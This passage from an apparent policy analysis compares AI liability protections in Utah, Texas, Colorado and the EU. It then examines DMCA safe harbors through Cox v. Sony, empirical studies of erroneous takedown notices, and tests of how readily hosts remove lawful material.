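Utah's defense, in the Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots*, requires much more of a company than SB 3444 does. The company must write a policy on how it involves licensed therapists, tests the chatbot before and after release, identifies foreseeable harm and responds to a user in immediate danger. The tests must check that the chatbot's output is no riskier for a user than therapy with a licensed human. The company must file the policy with the state and keep records of the underlying models, the training data and its safety work. The defense applies only if the company was complying with the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation.

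In return, the company gets a narrow defense, which works only against actions under two subsections of Utah's professional licensing law covering unlawful and unprofessional conduct. If a user dies and the family sues for negligence, the company can show the court its policy, but the defense doesn't apply. Utah also has a simpler safe harbor for businesses whose generative AI clearly discloses to consumers that it is not human. It protects them from fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

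Texas's statute, set out in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits developing AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. It creates a rebuttable presumption that the defendant used reasonable care, which the defendant gets without having to document anything. The presumption also matters little, because the prohibitions mostly require intent and a company that was merely careless has not violated them.

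Records matter more for a separate defense in the same statute. A court may not hold a company liable if the company discovered its own violation through outside feedback, adversarial testing or state guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's generative AI profile. Read literally, the defense requires the company to find the violation but does not mention fixing it.

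Colorado came closest to giving companies a legal presumption in return for documentation. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to manage the risk of discrimination, and required courts to presume that those who complied had taken reasonable care. Industry objected to the burden, and xAI sued to stop the law. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. The old law had been due to take effect in June, so no court applied its presumption.

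All three states aimed these protections at public enforcement. In Texas, only the attorney general or, in some cases, another state agency can enforce the statute, and Colorado's presumption applied to actions by the attorney general. The protections make it harder for the state to penalize a company, but an injured person who sues under ordinary negligence law does not have to overcome them.

### Lower fines

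Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, it must consider the commitments that a provider made in a code of practice. The article doesn't specify a discount, so nobody can yet say how much signing a code would lower a fine.

Texas law is more precise. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. Unlike the defense for self-discovered violations, the notice rule protects a company only if it fixes the violation.

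The AI Act also contains a presumption of conformity: if a provider follows a harmonized standard, an official European technical standard whose reference the EU has published, regulators must presume that it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The Code of Practice does not carry this presumption and has a weaker effect. Both benefits concern compliance with the Act and do not protect providers from lawsuits. National law, including the laws that carry out EU directives, still governs compensation, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*.

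### Ordinary evidence, and evidence for the other side

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. The law regulates automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care. Developers must document a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations for the businesses that use it. Developers and those businesses must keep compliance records for three years. The law offers no presumption of reasonable care, but Goodwin expects businesses to use governance frameworks to show reasonable care anyway (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). A court can believe the record, doubt it, or ask why the company tested for one problem and ignored another.

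A developer's statement of how its tool should be used carries more weight. If someone sues for discrimination, Colorado will divide liability according to fault, and a developer is generally not liable when a business uses its tool outside the intended or documented use. If a developer's manual forbids employers to reject applicants on the tool's score alone and an employer does so anyway, the manual may well protect the developer from liability. This rewards useful warnings, but it also rewards a developer for documenting a narrow intended use while its sales staff promise more.

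Europe is moving the other way. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the EU market after December 8, 2026, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim under it for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for defamation, copyright infringement or purely financial loss.

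Brackwater releases its model in July 2027, so the dead man's family could use the directive. They would first give the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the conversation in which the model advised him to stop the medication and a doctor's opinion on why he died. The court must then order Brackwater to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include tests of medical advice in the technical file, the Model Report, and the incident reports. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document, but the directive has no exemption for documents a company wrote for a regulator.

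If Brackwater refuses, or if the family shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that the model was defective. A missing copyright policy would not count as such a breach. Failing to assess systemic risk might, but Brackwater could reply that this duty concerns large-scale dangers, not bad advice to one patient. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. Brackwater can rebut each of these presumptions, and the court may reduce the compensation if the man was also at fault.

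Under the directive, the family doesn't have to prove that Brackwater was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, even if the maker took every reasonable step. The closest thing to a due diligence defense is proof that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is objective, so Brackwater could document extensive, honest testing and still lose if a published test it never ran would have exposed the defect. A careful record therefore gives the developer a limited defense and may give the claimant enough evidence to win.

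Article 15 also bars member states from limiting this liability in national law, so a European country could not copy SB 3444 for injuries the directive covers. The start will be uneven, since in late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve states had drafts, and five had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

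A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose claims depend on a company's fault. It would have let claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under some conditions, made courts presume that a company's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, with no agreement expected, so each country's own rules still govern fault-based claims.

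### Cox v. Sony, and a shield with less to shield

The internet provider Cox Communications kept records of its customers' copyright infringement, and both sides used them in court. In 2013 and 2014, record companies and other music owners sent Cox at least 163,148 notices that its subscribers were sharing songs illegally, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Cox could match the internet addresses in the notices to accounts, but not to the person in a household who had downloaded the song.

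Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings and could end with the subscriber losing the account. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement over the two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Section 512 does not require internet access providers to take anything down, because they store nothing, but its condition about repeat infringers still applies to them. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court held that Cox had no safe harbor because it had not reasonably carried out its policy.

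Sony and other owners sued in 2018. They argued that Cox was a contributory infringer, meaning it was responsible for helping its subscribers infringe. The jury agreed, found the infringement willful and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but upheld contributory liability. It relied heavily on Cox's own records, which had shown the jury that Cox knew of particular repeat infringements, traced them to particular customers and kept those customers to avoid losing revenue.

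On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve customers known to infringe is not enough. Thomas cited Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as signs that it had discouraged infringement, so the history that had helped convince the jury now supported the defense.

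The music companies had argued that this reading would make the 1998 safe harbor pointless, since providers would have no liability to escape. Cox's lawyer had agreed at the hearing that the safe harbor would not "do anything at all" in future, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*. Thomas replied that failing to qualify for a defense does not make anyone liable.

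Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the evidence did not show that it meant to help anyone infringe. But she objected to limiting contributory liability to two forms, when earlier decisions had left room for others such as aiding and abetting. In her view, the majority "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability, whatever they know about infringement and however they respond to it. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), however, call the decision a "welcome corrective" in *Getting Online Copyright Right*.

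Sotomayor's point about incentives holds even if the majority read the law correctly. A safe harbor is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Suppose that meeting the conditions costs a company $3 million a year, and that without protection it would expect to pay $10 million a year in damages. Complying leaves it $7 million better off. If a court decision cuts the expected damages to $1 million, complying leaves it $2 million worse off. The company then needs some other reason to follow the procedure, even though the protection on offer has not changed.

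Hosts such as YouTube still face more legal risk than Cox does. Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) quotes lawyers who expect reputable platforms to keep acting on notices, partly to protect their relations with the content industries. The law professor Justin Hughes pointed to vicarious liability, which requires no intent and applies when a company profits directly from infringement it could control. Cox escaped it because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. A court could find direct profit where infringing videos draw viewers to a site.

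If lawmakers or courts first narrow AI developers' liability, a later offer of protection in exchange for safety records will attract few developers, or only those that already have good records. Widening liability, as the Product Liability Directive does, would make such an offer more valuable, although the directive itself rules one out.

### What each rule does to a precaution

If a model has a 4% chance of causing $100 million of harm to other people, and a $2 million precaution would cut that chance to 1%, the precaution reduces expected harm from $4 million to $1 million. That $3 million reduction is more than the precaution costs, so it is worth taking. Whether the developer takes it depends on how much of the harm the developer would have to pay for. The figures below are in millions of dollars and leave out the cost of the paperwork.

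| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the precaution | With it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Take it |
| Immunity for publishing documents | 0 | 2 | Skip it |
| Presumption of care that claimants rebut in half of cases | 2 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | Skip it |
| Presumption of care that claimants rebut in three-quarters of cases | 3 | 0.75 + 2 = 2.75 | Take it |
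| Immunity only for developers that take the precaution | 4 | 2 | Take it |

If claimants rebut the presumption in a share *p* of cases, the developer expects to pay 4*p* without the precaution and *p* + 2 with it. These costs are equal when *p* = 2/3, so the precaution saves money only if claimants succeed in more than two-thirds of cases. Other obstacles to claims have the same effect. If a developer expects 40% of victims to give up or never learn which model hurt them, it expects to pay for only 60% of the harm even under full liability. That is less than two-thirds, so it skips the precaution.

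The two-thirds figure assumes that claimants do equally well against careful and careless developers. A court that can see what happened inside the company should be better at telling the two apart. If developers that took the precaution always won, they would pay only its $2 million cost, while skipping it would still cost $4*p* million. Taking the precaution would then be cheaper once claimants won against more than half of the careless developers. Access to internal records therefore affects how much a presumption weakens the incentive to take the precaution, because courts often need those records to tell careful companies from careless ones.

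The example also assumes that the developer can afford the damages. In a disaster on the scale SB 3444 addresses, it might go bankrupt first, and even under full liability it would then pay for much less than the harm. This possibility supports regulation before release or compulsory insurance, but not immunity, which would lower the developer's share further.

### Protection with conditions, or documents that claimants can read

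In the table, developers have the strongest incentive to take the precaution when only those that take it get immunity. Skipping it then costs them $2 million more than taking it, compared with $1 million more under full liability. Supporters of conditional protection want to write that incentive into law. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) proposes a copyright "AI harbour" modeled on Section 512, with different duties for each kind of company. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would curate their datasets, make the model less likely to reproduce training works, and watermark its outputs. Companies that offer the model to the public would filter outputs, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers. A new AI Division in the US Copyright Office would certify and audit companies.

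The audits are the main improvement on SB 3444, under which a published protocol can be enough and no one has to check it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI policy analyst Dean Ball proposed another scheme that relies on certification. Private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify frontier developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. These specialist bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature can, but they would have a reason to be lenient because they would want developers to choose them. Much would depend on whether the government was willing to withdraw approval from lax bodies.

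Conditional protection has drawbacks even when the certifier is honest and competent. In the example, a certified developer's model still has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and the victims would get nothing from the developer. Suppose someone invents a second precaution that costs $500,000 and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%. It would prevent $800,000 in expected harm, but a developer that is already immune gains nothing by adopting it until the certifier adds it to the list. Under full liability, the developer would have a reason to look for such a precaution itself. Conditional protection works best where outsiders know which precautions matter, which is often not the case in frontier AI.

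Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and his co-authors take nearly the opposite view of what records are for. They argue that documentation gives developers a stronger incentive to take care when claimants can obtain it for a lawsuit through discovery. If an engineer reports a serious flaw in writing, a jury may read the report, so managers who ignore it take a larger risk than if nobody had written it down. In terms of the example, discoverable records raise the share of careless developers that lose.

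Companies can respond by changing what they write. Reed Smith advises clients to set up procedures that protect privileged legal analysis, and warns that in-house lawyers' messages are not privileged in many EU countries. This advice shows that companies expect courts to read their files. Some will describe problems more vaguely or move frank discussions to phone calls. A right to demand documents does little to prevent this, because the Product Liability Directive covers only evidence the defendant has. For example, a company that never tested for dangerous medical advice has no test results to disclose.

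The AI Act fills part of that gap by obliging Brackwater to test its model and record the results, and the directive gives an injured person a way to obtain them. The random test examples that the Code requires for the AI Office could be especially useful to a claimant. But Brackwater still chooses most of the questions it asks the model about medicine, and a test that leaves out heart patients would give this family very little evidence.

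## Checking whether takedown notices were true

A takedown notice is a short signed record, and outsiders can check it far more easily than most of the files Brackwater has to keep. If the page still exists, anyone who has the notice can open the address it gives and compare the material there with the work the sender named.

Getting the notices is harder, because Section 512 doesn't require anyone to publish them. Much of the research relies on Lumen, a public archive formerly called Chilling Effects, to which Google and a few other companies voluntarily send copies. One notice can contain hundreds of requests, each to remove one link, so an error rate per notice can't be compared directly with an error rate per request.

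### Notices that people wrote

In 2006 the legal researchers Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published a study of all 876 notices the archive had received between January 2002 and August 2005. Nearly 10% lacked something the statute requires. Another 31% raised a serious question about the copyright claim itself, according to the later report by Urban and colleagues. Either the uploader had a possible defense such as fair use, or the sender was claiming something that copyright protects weakly or not at all.

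The law professor Eric Goldman reviewed an early version in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter* (Goldman, 2005). He was surprised that so few notices had formal defects, since in his experience hardly anyone wrote a valid one. He also pointed out that nobody could say how much damage the bad notices had done without knowing how the hosts had responded.

People wrote most of those notices one at a time. Google received only 734 between March 2002 and August 2005, according to Erickson and Kretschmer's review of the research. By late 2015 its web search was receiving about 17 million requests a week.

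### Notices that software wrote

Rightsholders had begun to hire enforcement companies whose software searches the web for a title, collects the addresses where it seems to appear, and sends them to Google in bulk. To find out how accurate such requests were, Urban and colleagues obtained the notices in Lumen for May to October 2013. The 288,675 notices contained 108 million requests, 99.8% of them for Google's web search. The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random and, with law students, compared the work named in each one with the material Google was asked to remove. They trained the students and spot-checked their work.

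In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the reported material plainly didn't match the work it was said to copy. HBO's enforcement company reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of *Girls*. The British music industry's association, BPI, reported the film *The House of Usher* on behalf of the singer Usher. Software that matches keywords will make such mistakes when a title is an ordinary word or name. Other mismatches are harder to explain, such as a request that mistook a Dutch e-book for the television series *Newsroom*. If the sample is representative, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests named the wrong material, within a margin of error that runs from 2 million to 7 million.

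A larger group, 15.4%, didn't properly identify the work or the material. Usually the link led to a page of search results or a long list of files, so Google couldn't tell which item the sender meant. These requests aren't necessarily false. A page of results on a pirate site may well include the film, but removing the link also hides everything else on that page.

Besides these problems of identification, some requests had doubtful legal claims. In 7.3% of requests, the material had some features that favor fair use. Many of these were remixes, cover versions or ringtones. Another 2.3% concerned something other than copyright, such as a trademark. Altogether, 28.4% of requests had at least one problem, and some had several. The peer-reviewed version of the study puts the total at 31%, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*.

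Only a handful of requests in the sample raised any doubt about the signature, the contact details or the sworn statement of authority, probably because Google's web form requires them. Seng's *Copyrighting Copywrongs* (2021) found the same contrast in a computer analysis of more than three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015. Signatures and required statements were missing at a rate of 0.02% in the years to 2012. But 5.5% of notices contained a complaint that didn't describe the copyrighted work, and 9.8% contained a complaint with no link to remove.

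The 9.8% error rate is less serious than it sounds, because a complaint without a link removes nothing. Seng suggests that some senders' software deleted doubtful links before submission and left the empty complaints behind. If so, some of these errors resulted from caution. A few large senders had almost no empty complaints, which shows that the others could have avoided them.

His most revealing test used defunct file-sharing sites. The US government shut down Megaupload in January 2012, and several similar sites closed or stopped sharing files within months. Seng allowed senders 90 days to notice each closure, then counted the requests that still asked Google to remove links to those sites. He found 2.74 million by the end of 2015, 0.23% of all requests. Eleven of the thirty largest senders sent none. One enforcement company, DtecNet, sent more than a million, nearly 2% of its total. Removing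 a dead link harms nobody, but each request came with a statement that its contents were accurate, and a sender who had opened the link would have known they weren't.

Automated systems also repeat their mistakes. Between August and December 2011, NBCUniversal named one of its employees as the copyright owner in notices covering 132,299 requests. Google rejected only 2.4% of the requests. The works may well have been NBCUniversal's, so most of the removals may have been justified, but for months nobody at either company seems to have read the line naming the owner.

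### Notices from individuals and small businesses

Large senders dominate the web-search sample, so it provides little information about photographers, illustrators or private individuals. Urban and colleagues therefore drew a separate sample of 1,732 requests from the roughly 33,000 that concerned Google's image search in the same six months. Software sent few of these requests. The senders were mostly individuals and small businesses, and much of the material they wanted removed was on social media, blogs and personal websites.

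Of these requests, 70.2% were questionable. That figure needs taking apart, because a single woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, had sent 52.9% of the sample. She was mostly trying to remove forum posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, and none of her requests made a proper copyright claim. Among everyone else's, 36.8% were questionable. (The two groups add up: 52.9% plus 36.8% of the remaining 47.1% is 70.2%.)

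| Problem | Web search | Image search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong material | 4.2% | Not counted separately |
| Doesn't properly identify the work or the material | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Not about copyright, or copyright is weak | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Sender may not own the copyright | Very few | 6.1% |
| Work probably out of copyright | Not listed | 1.0% |
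| Any problem | 28.4% | 36.8% |

Software's mistakes were mostly in identifying material, while people usually knew which picture they meant but were wrong, or might have been wrong, about the law. Many wanted a photograph removed because they appeared in it, although copyright normally belongs to the photographer. A French theme park wanted an image removed because it no longer matched the park's branding. Joe Karaganis, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak for its article *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that human senders were worse on average, but that the volume of automated notices makes human review almost impossible. Google similarly wrote in an article for the American Bar Association that smaller senders made proportionately more errors and that the vast majority of the notices it received were well founded.

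One determined person can dominate a small channel, as Miller did. Erickson and Kretschmer report that Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren found a similar concentration in Israel, where a single entity had sent 65% of the notices in their sample. The average error rate in such a sample mostly reflects one sender's errors, so it is more useful for a host to work out which senders to check.

### How many questionable requests succeed

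Google has the same reasons as any host to favor removal, and it granted 97.5% of the requests it received, according to TorrentFreak. Suppose it receives a million requests, of which 280,000 (28%) are questionable, and refuses 25,000. If all the refused requests are questionable, it still grants 255,000 questionable ones. If it refuses requests without regard to quality, it turns down 2.5% of the questionable ones and grants 273,000. The actual number granted is between these two figures as long as Google is better than chance at identifying questionable requests.

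The same calculation for requests that name the wrong material gives a much wider range. Of the 42,000 such requests in a million, between 17,000 and 40,950 succeed. So a company could refuse only 2.5% of all requests and still stop more than half of the clearest errors, if it could find them. This is only a rough guide to what Google did, because the 97.5% success rate comes from 2011 and 2012, before the sample. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some of the notices it had refused from Lumen, so the sample probably has a smaller share of errors than the requests Google received.

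A high grant rate doesn't show that the requests were good. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a detailed attack on the 2016 report, questions the finding that 30% of requests were bad, since Google found 97% of them compliant. Both figures can be right, because the 97% measures what Google decided and the 2016 researchers were testing those decisions.

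### Why questionable doesn't mean wrong

The researchers marked a request as questionable if it had a visible problem that deserved a human look, so the 255,000 successful questionable requests in the example should not all be counted as lawful pages that disappeared. Urban and Quilter had similarly described their doubtful claims as ones that "presented an obvious question for a court", as quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Study Chronicles DMCA Abuses*. A court might well have decided in the sender's favor.

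The gap can be especially wide for fair use. The reviewers didn't fully analyze fair use, and Nova Southeastern University's critique makes a good point about the categories they used. US law requires a license to distribute a cover version of a song, and a remix may well infringe. The critique also mentions a case about a university's course readings in which the judge needed 213 pages to decide 48 fair use claims. Students reviewing a sample of 1,826 requests could not analyze each one in that much depth.

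About 70% of the web-search requests concerned torrent sites, which help users download files from one another, or search engines for downloadable files. A vague request about such a site is a defective record, but it probably often gets a real infringing copy removed. The image-search requests are more worrying, though there were very few of them, because more than half of those with a possible fair use defense targeted news sites.

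The 4.2% is the firmest figure, because matching a title to a file requires little legal judgment. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because about 26% of the sampled pages were missing and the researchers assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Among the pages they could see, the rate was 5.7%. Seng thinks the study's error rates are an upper bound, because reviewers could examine only pages that had survived the takedown, and lawful pages tend to survive while infringing ones disappear. That would be right if the researchers had left the missing pages out of the sample.

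### What a sample from Google can show

Google received 99.4% of the notices in the 2013 set. Google owns YouTube but doesn't send its notices to Lumen, so the set excludes them. Urban and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the set to all takedown notices. Most of the companies they interviewed get few notices and have employees read them. The error rates on those companies' notices could be lower or higher, and the public archive doesn't show which.

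A post on a University of Akron blog called the study narrow and misleading, and Nova Southeastern University stresses that Google helped to pay for it. The researchers disclosed Google's gift and said that no funder had directed the work or seen results before release. Google benefits from the finding that senders make many mistakes, so its funding is a reason to examine the method closely. The method holds up fairly well, since the researchers gave senders the benefit of the doubt on missing pages and vague descriptions.

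The critique is less convincing about Miller. It argues that because one person accounts for more than half the requests in the random draw, the draw must have gone wrong and the researchers should have drawn again. But in the full set, she had sent nearly a million requests of various kinds across Google's services in six months. Redrawing the sample until it contained fewer heavy senders like her would have produced a worse estimate.

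Its strongest objection is that the study doesn't separate clerical errors from abuse. A notice from someone who confused two television shows counts the same as one sent to silence a critic.

### Using notices against competitors and critics

In Urban and Quilter's study, 57% of the notices to Google targeted a competitor of the sender. Many senders therefore stood to gain from a removal whether or not the claim was true. That isn't proof of abuse, because businesses do copy each other's product descriptions and photographs. In the image-search sample, about 6% of the requests from senders other than Miller concerned product photographs, and the sender and the target were typically in the same line of business.

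Critics are the other common target. Automattic (2017), which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, told the US Copyright Office that abusive notices were a common problem for it and that some aimed to censor legitimate criticism. As a host, Automattic has an interest in lighter duties, but courts have also seen notices used against critics. In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), a maker of voting machines had sent notices against people who published its employees' emails about problems with the machines. A federal court in California held that the company had knowingly misrepresented its rights.

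Some of this abuse would pass the researchers' test. Suppose that a newspaper reports on a fraudster in March 2024. The fraudster copies the article onto a new blog, dates the post January 2024, and sends Google a notice claiming that the newspaper stole it. A reviewer who compares the two texts will find a perfect match. The notice names the right work and the right address, and the only false statement is who wrote it first. The 4.2% can't include cases like this, so a low rate of mismatches says nothing about how often people lie about ownership. (False ownership claims are also a problem in YouTube's automated matching system, Content ID.)

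In November 2023 Google sued people it accused of using dozens of accounts to send thousands of false takedown notices against their competitors. It said the notices had led it to remove the websites of more than 100,000 businesses from its search results. Google could connect the notices because it had the account records, but a shop owner who lost one listing would have seen only a single complaint from a stranger.

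### Why the penalty for false notices rarely applies

Section 512(f) makes senders of false notices liable only if they "knowingly" misrepresent something material, and courts have read that word in the sender's favor. In *Rossi v. MPAA* (2004), Hollywood's trade association had not tried to download any films before it reported a site that advertised full-length ones. The federal appeals court for the western states held that a sender needs only an honest belief that the material infringes, even if the belief is unreasonable. Goldman wrote the next year that *Rossi* appeared to have substantially weakened the remedy, although *Diebold* suggested that the remedy still had some force.

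*Lenz v. Universal*, a case about a video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, seemed to strengthen the check on false notices by requiring senders to consider fair use. The appeals court also held that someone in Lenz's position could claim at least nominal damages without having lost money. But it kept the test from *Rossi*, so a rightsholder that had considered fair use and honestly concluded that the use wasn't fair would win, even if a court would have disagreed. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but only if the sender already thought it highly probable that the use was lawful, and Lenz couldn't show that.

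This leaves a sender with little reason to look. Universal's assistant at least watched the videos. Keyword-matching software doesn't assess fair use, and the company running it may honestly know nothing about any particular link. In its first opinion, in 2015, the court suggested that computer programs could be a good-faith way to handle large volumes. It removed that passage when it amended the opinion in 2016, so *Lenz* doesn't settle how much checking an automated sender has to do. Seng argues that all 2.74 million requests about dead sites were knowing misrepresentations, because a reasonably careful sender would have noticed. That argument relies on the standard in *Diebold*, a trial court decision, and is hard to reconcile with *Rossi*.

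A case can survive if there is good evidence of what the sender knew. When film studios sued the file host Hotfile, it counterclaimed that Warner Brothers had removed files Warner didn't own, including a free program made by a German company. Warner admitted that its staff hadn't downloaded or reviewed files before marking them for removal. In 2013 the judge let the counterclaim proceed, finding evidence that Warner "intentionally targeted files it knew it had no right to remove". Hotfile had an advantage over Lenz because it was already in court with Warner and could demand internal documents.

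Most targets are in a much weaker position. Lenz had a free lawyer and her case still took more than a decade, which is longer than most people will fight over a home video. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the two sides settled the following year without a trial.

Some invented figures illustrate how this affects a sender's incentives. Suppose one false request in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and each lawsuit costs the sender $50,000. A false request then costs 50 cents on average. If 4.2% of requests are false, the expected cost is about 2 cents per request. Paying someone $20 an hour to check each link for 30 seconds costs about 17 cents per link, eight times as much. The check would pay for itself only if at least one in about 12,600 false requests led to a lawsuit.

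Urban and colleagues propose raising the penalty for false notices, making damages easier to win, and extending the perjury clause to cover the infringement claim as well as the sender's authority. Seng would make senders validate their links and put the persistently careless in a slower queue, which a company could do without waiting for a victim to sue. The US Copyright Office was more cautious in its 2020 review of Section 512, suggesting that the effects of *Lenz* be monitored and that Congress consider clarifying what senders must do about fair use, according to Authors Alliance (2020).

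The remedy doesn't cover mere carelessness. *A First-Hand Look at the Messy Underbelly of DMCA 512(c) Takedowns*, published on Eric Goldman's blog in February 2026, describes a notice that took a public-domain document offline. The sender apologized, called such mistakes extremely rare, and said he had probably clicked the line above or below the one he wanted. If that is true, he didn't knowingly misrepresent anything, so Section 512(f) doesn't make him pay.

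## Checking what hosts removed and whether infringement fell

The host that took the public-domain document offline faced no penalty for the mistake either. Section 512 shields hosts that remove material in good faith, so a host that does so wrongly risks little more than annoying a customer, but it can lose the safe harbor if it wrongly refuses a removal request.

Invented figures show how strongly this favors removal. Suppose a wrong removal costs a host $5 in lost goodwill, and one wrong refusal in 50 ends in the ordinary minimum award of $750, so a wrong refusal costs $15 on average. If the host thinks a notice has a probability *q* of being right, refusing costs it 15*q* dollars on average and removing costs 5(1 − *q*). Removing is cheaper whenever *q* is above 25%, so the host will take down material even when it thinks there is almost a 75% chance that the material is lawful. Checking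 notices also costs more than it saves. If 30% of notices are wrong, a host that removes everything unread loses $1.50 per notice, while ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs $5.

These calculations leave out legal fees, which would make the host more likely to remove material, and pride, principle and reputation, which might make it less likely to.

### Complaints about plainly lawful material

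Researchers can test a host by posting something lawful and then complaining about it under another name. They know in advance that the host should leave the material up, so they avoid the disputes about fair use that arise in studies of real notices.

In 2004, Sjoera Nas tested ten Dutch internet providers for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. The group opened an account with each provider, posted a famous 19th-century political essay whose copyright had long expired, and sent the provider an infringement notice. Seven removed the essay, according to a list of over-removal studies from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Because the sample was small, the share of all Dutch providers that would have removed it could have been anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even if these ten were typical.

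Christian Ahlert and co-authors at Oxford ran a similar test with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Erickson and Kretschmer report in their review that the providers removed the material in nearly all cases. According to the Stanford list, however, the researchers approached one British provider and one American one. The British provider removed the passage without question, while the American one asked for the statements that Section 512 requires, including the one under penalty of perjury. Two providers are too few to establish a removal rate, but the American reply suggests that formal requirements stop at least the laziest false complaints.

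In India, Rishabh Dara sent seven companies increasingly unreasonable takedown requests about copyright and other matters. Six removed more than they had to, and some took down material nobody had complained about. In Israel, Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren argued for using this kind of test, which they called "black box tinkering", as a general method because platforms rarely tell researchers how they handle requests.

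Such tests show that some hosts didn't read what they were removing. They can't show how often hosts wrongly remove material in practice, since that depends on how many real notices are false. The compiler of the Stanford list, who used to handle removals at Google, also points out that many of these studies come from academics or advocates who particularly want to protect free expression. Hardly anyone has run the opposite test, reporting real violations and counting the hosts that ignore them.

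### What hosts say, and how often they refuse

Urban and colleagues confidentially interviewed 29 online services and six large senders of notices, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017a)*. More than half of the services received only dozens or hundreds of notices a year and had people read them. Even so, most of these smaller services said they removed material when they were unsure of the claim, according to WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016). The few that spent money resisting bad notices usually did so because of company culture, not because it paid.

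A company gains little by admitting that it deletes its customers' lawful work, so the admission is fairly credible, even though hosts benefit from the safe harbor and have reasons to blame the law for their own caution.

Hosts differ widely in how much they refuse. Between January and June 2026, Microsoft's Bing search engine accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million links that copyright owners asked it to remove, though that count covers only requests that met the formal requirements. In the same six months, Reddit removed 258,855 of 465,803 reported items, or 56%, as Van der Sar reported in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. Reddit rejected 30% of the notices outright. One came from a religious organization that wanted it to remove two posts that reproduced an internal announcement and criticized it at length. Reddit refused because it judged the posts to be fair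 use.

Reddit and Bing operate under the same statute, so a host can legally refuse takedown notices, at least if it can afford reviewers. Smaller hosts have less money for review, and bad notices use it up. Automattic, for example, handled 838 unusable reports from a single sender in half a year, according to its *Transparency Report Update* (2026).

### Parodies, and Europe's stricter rule

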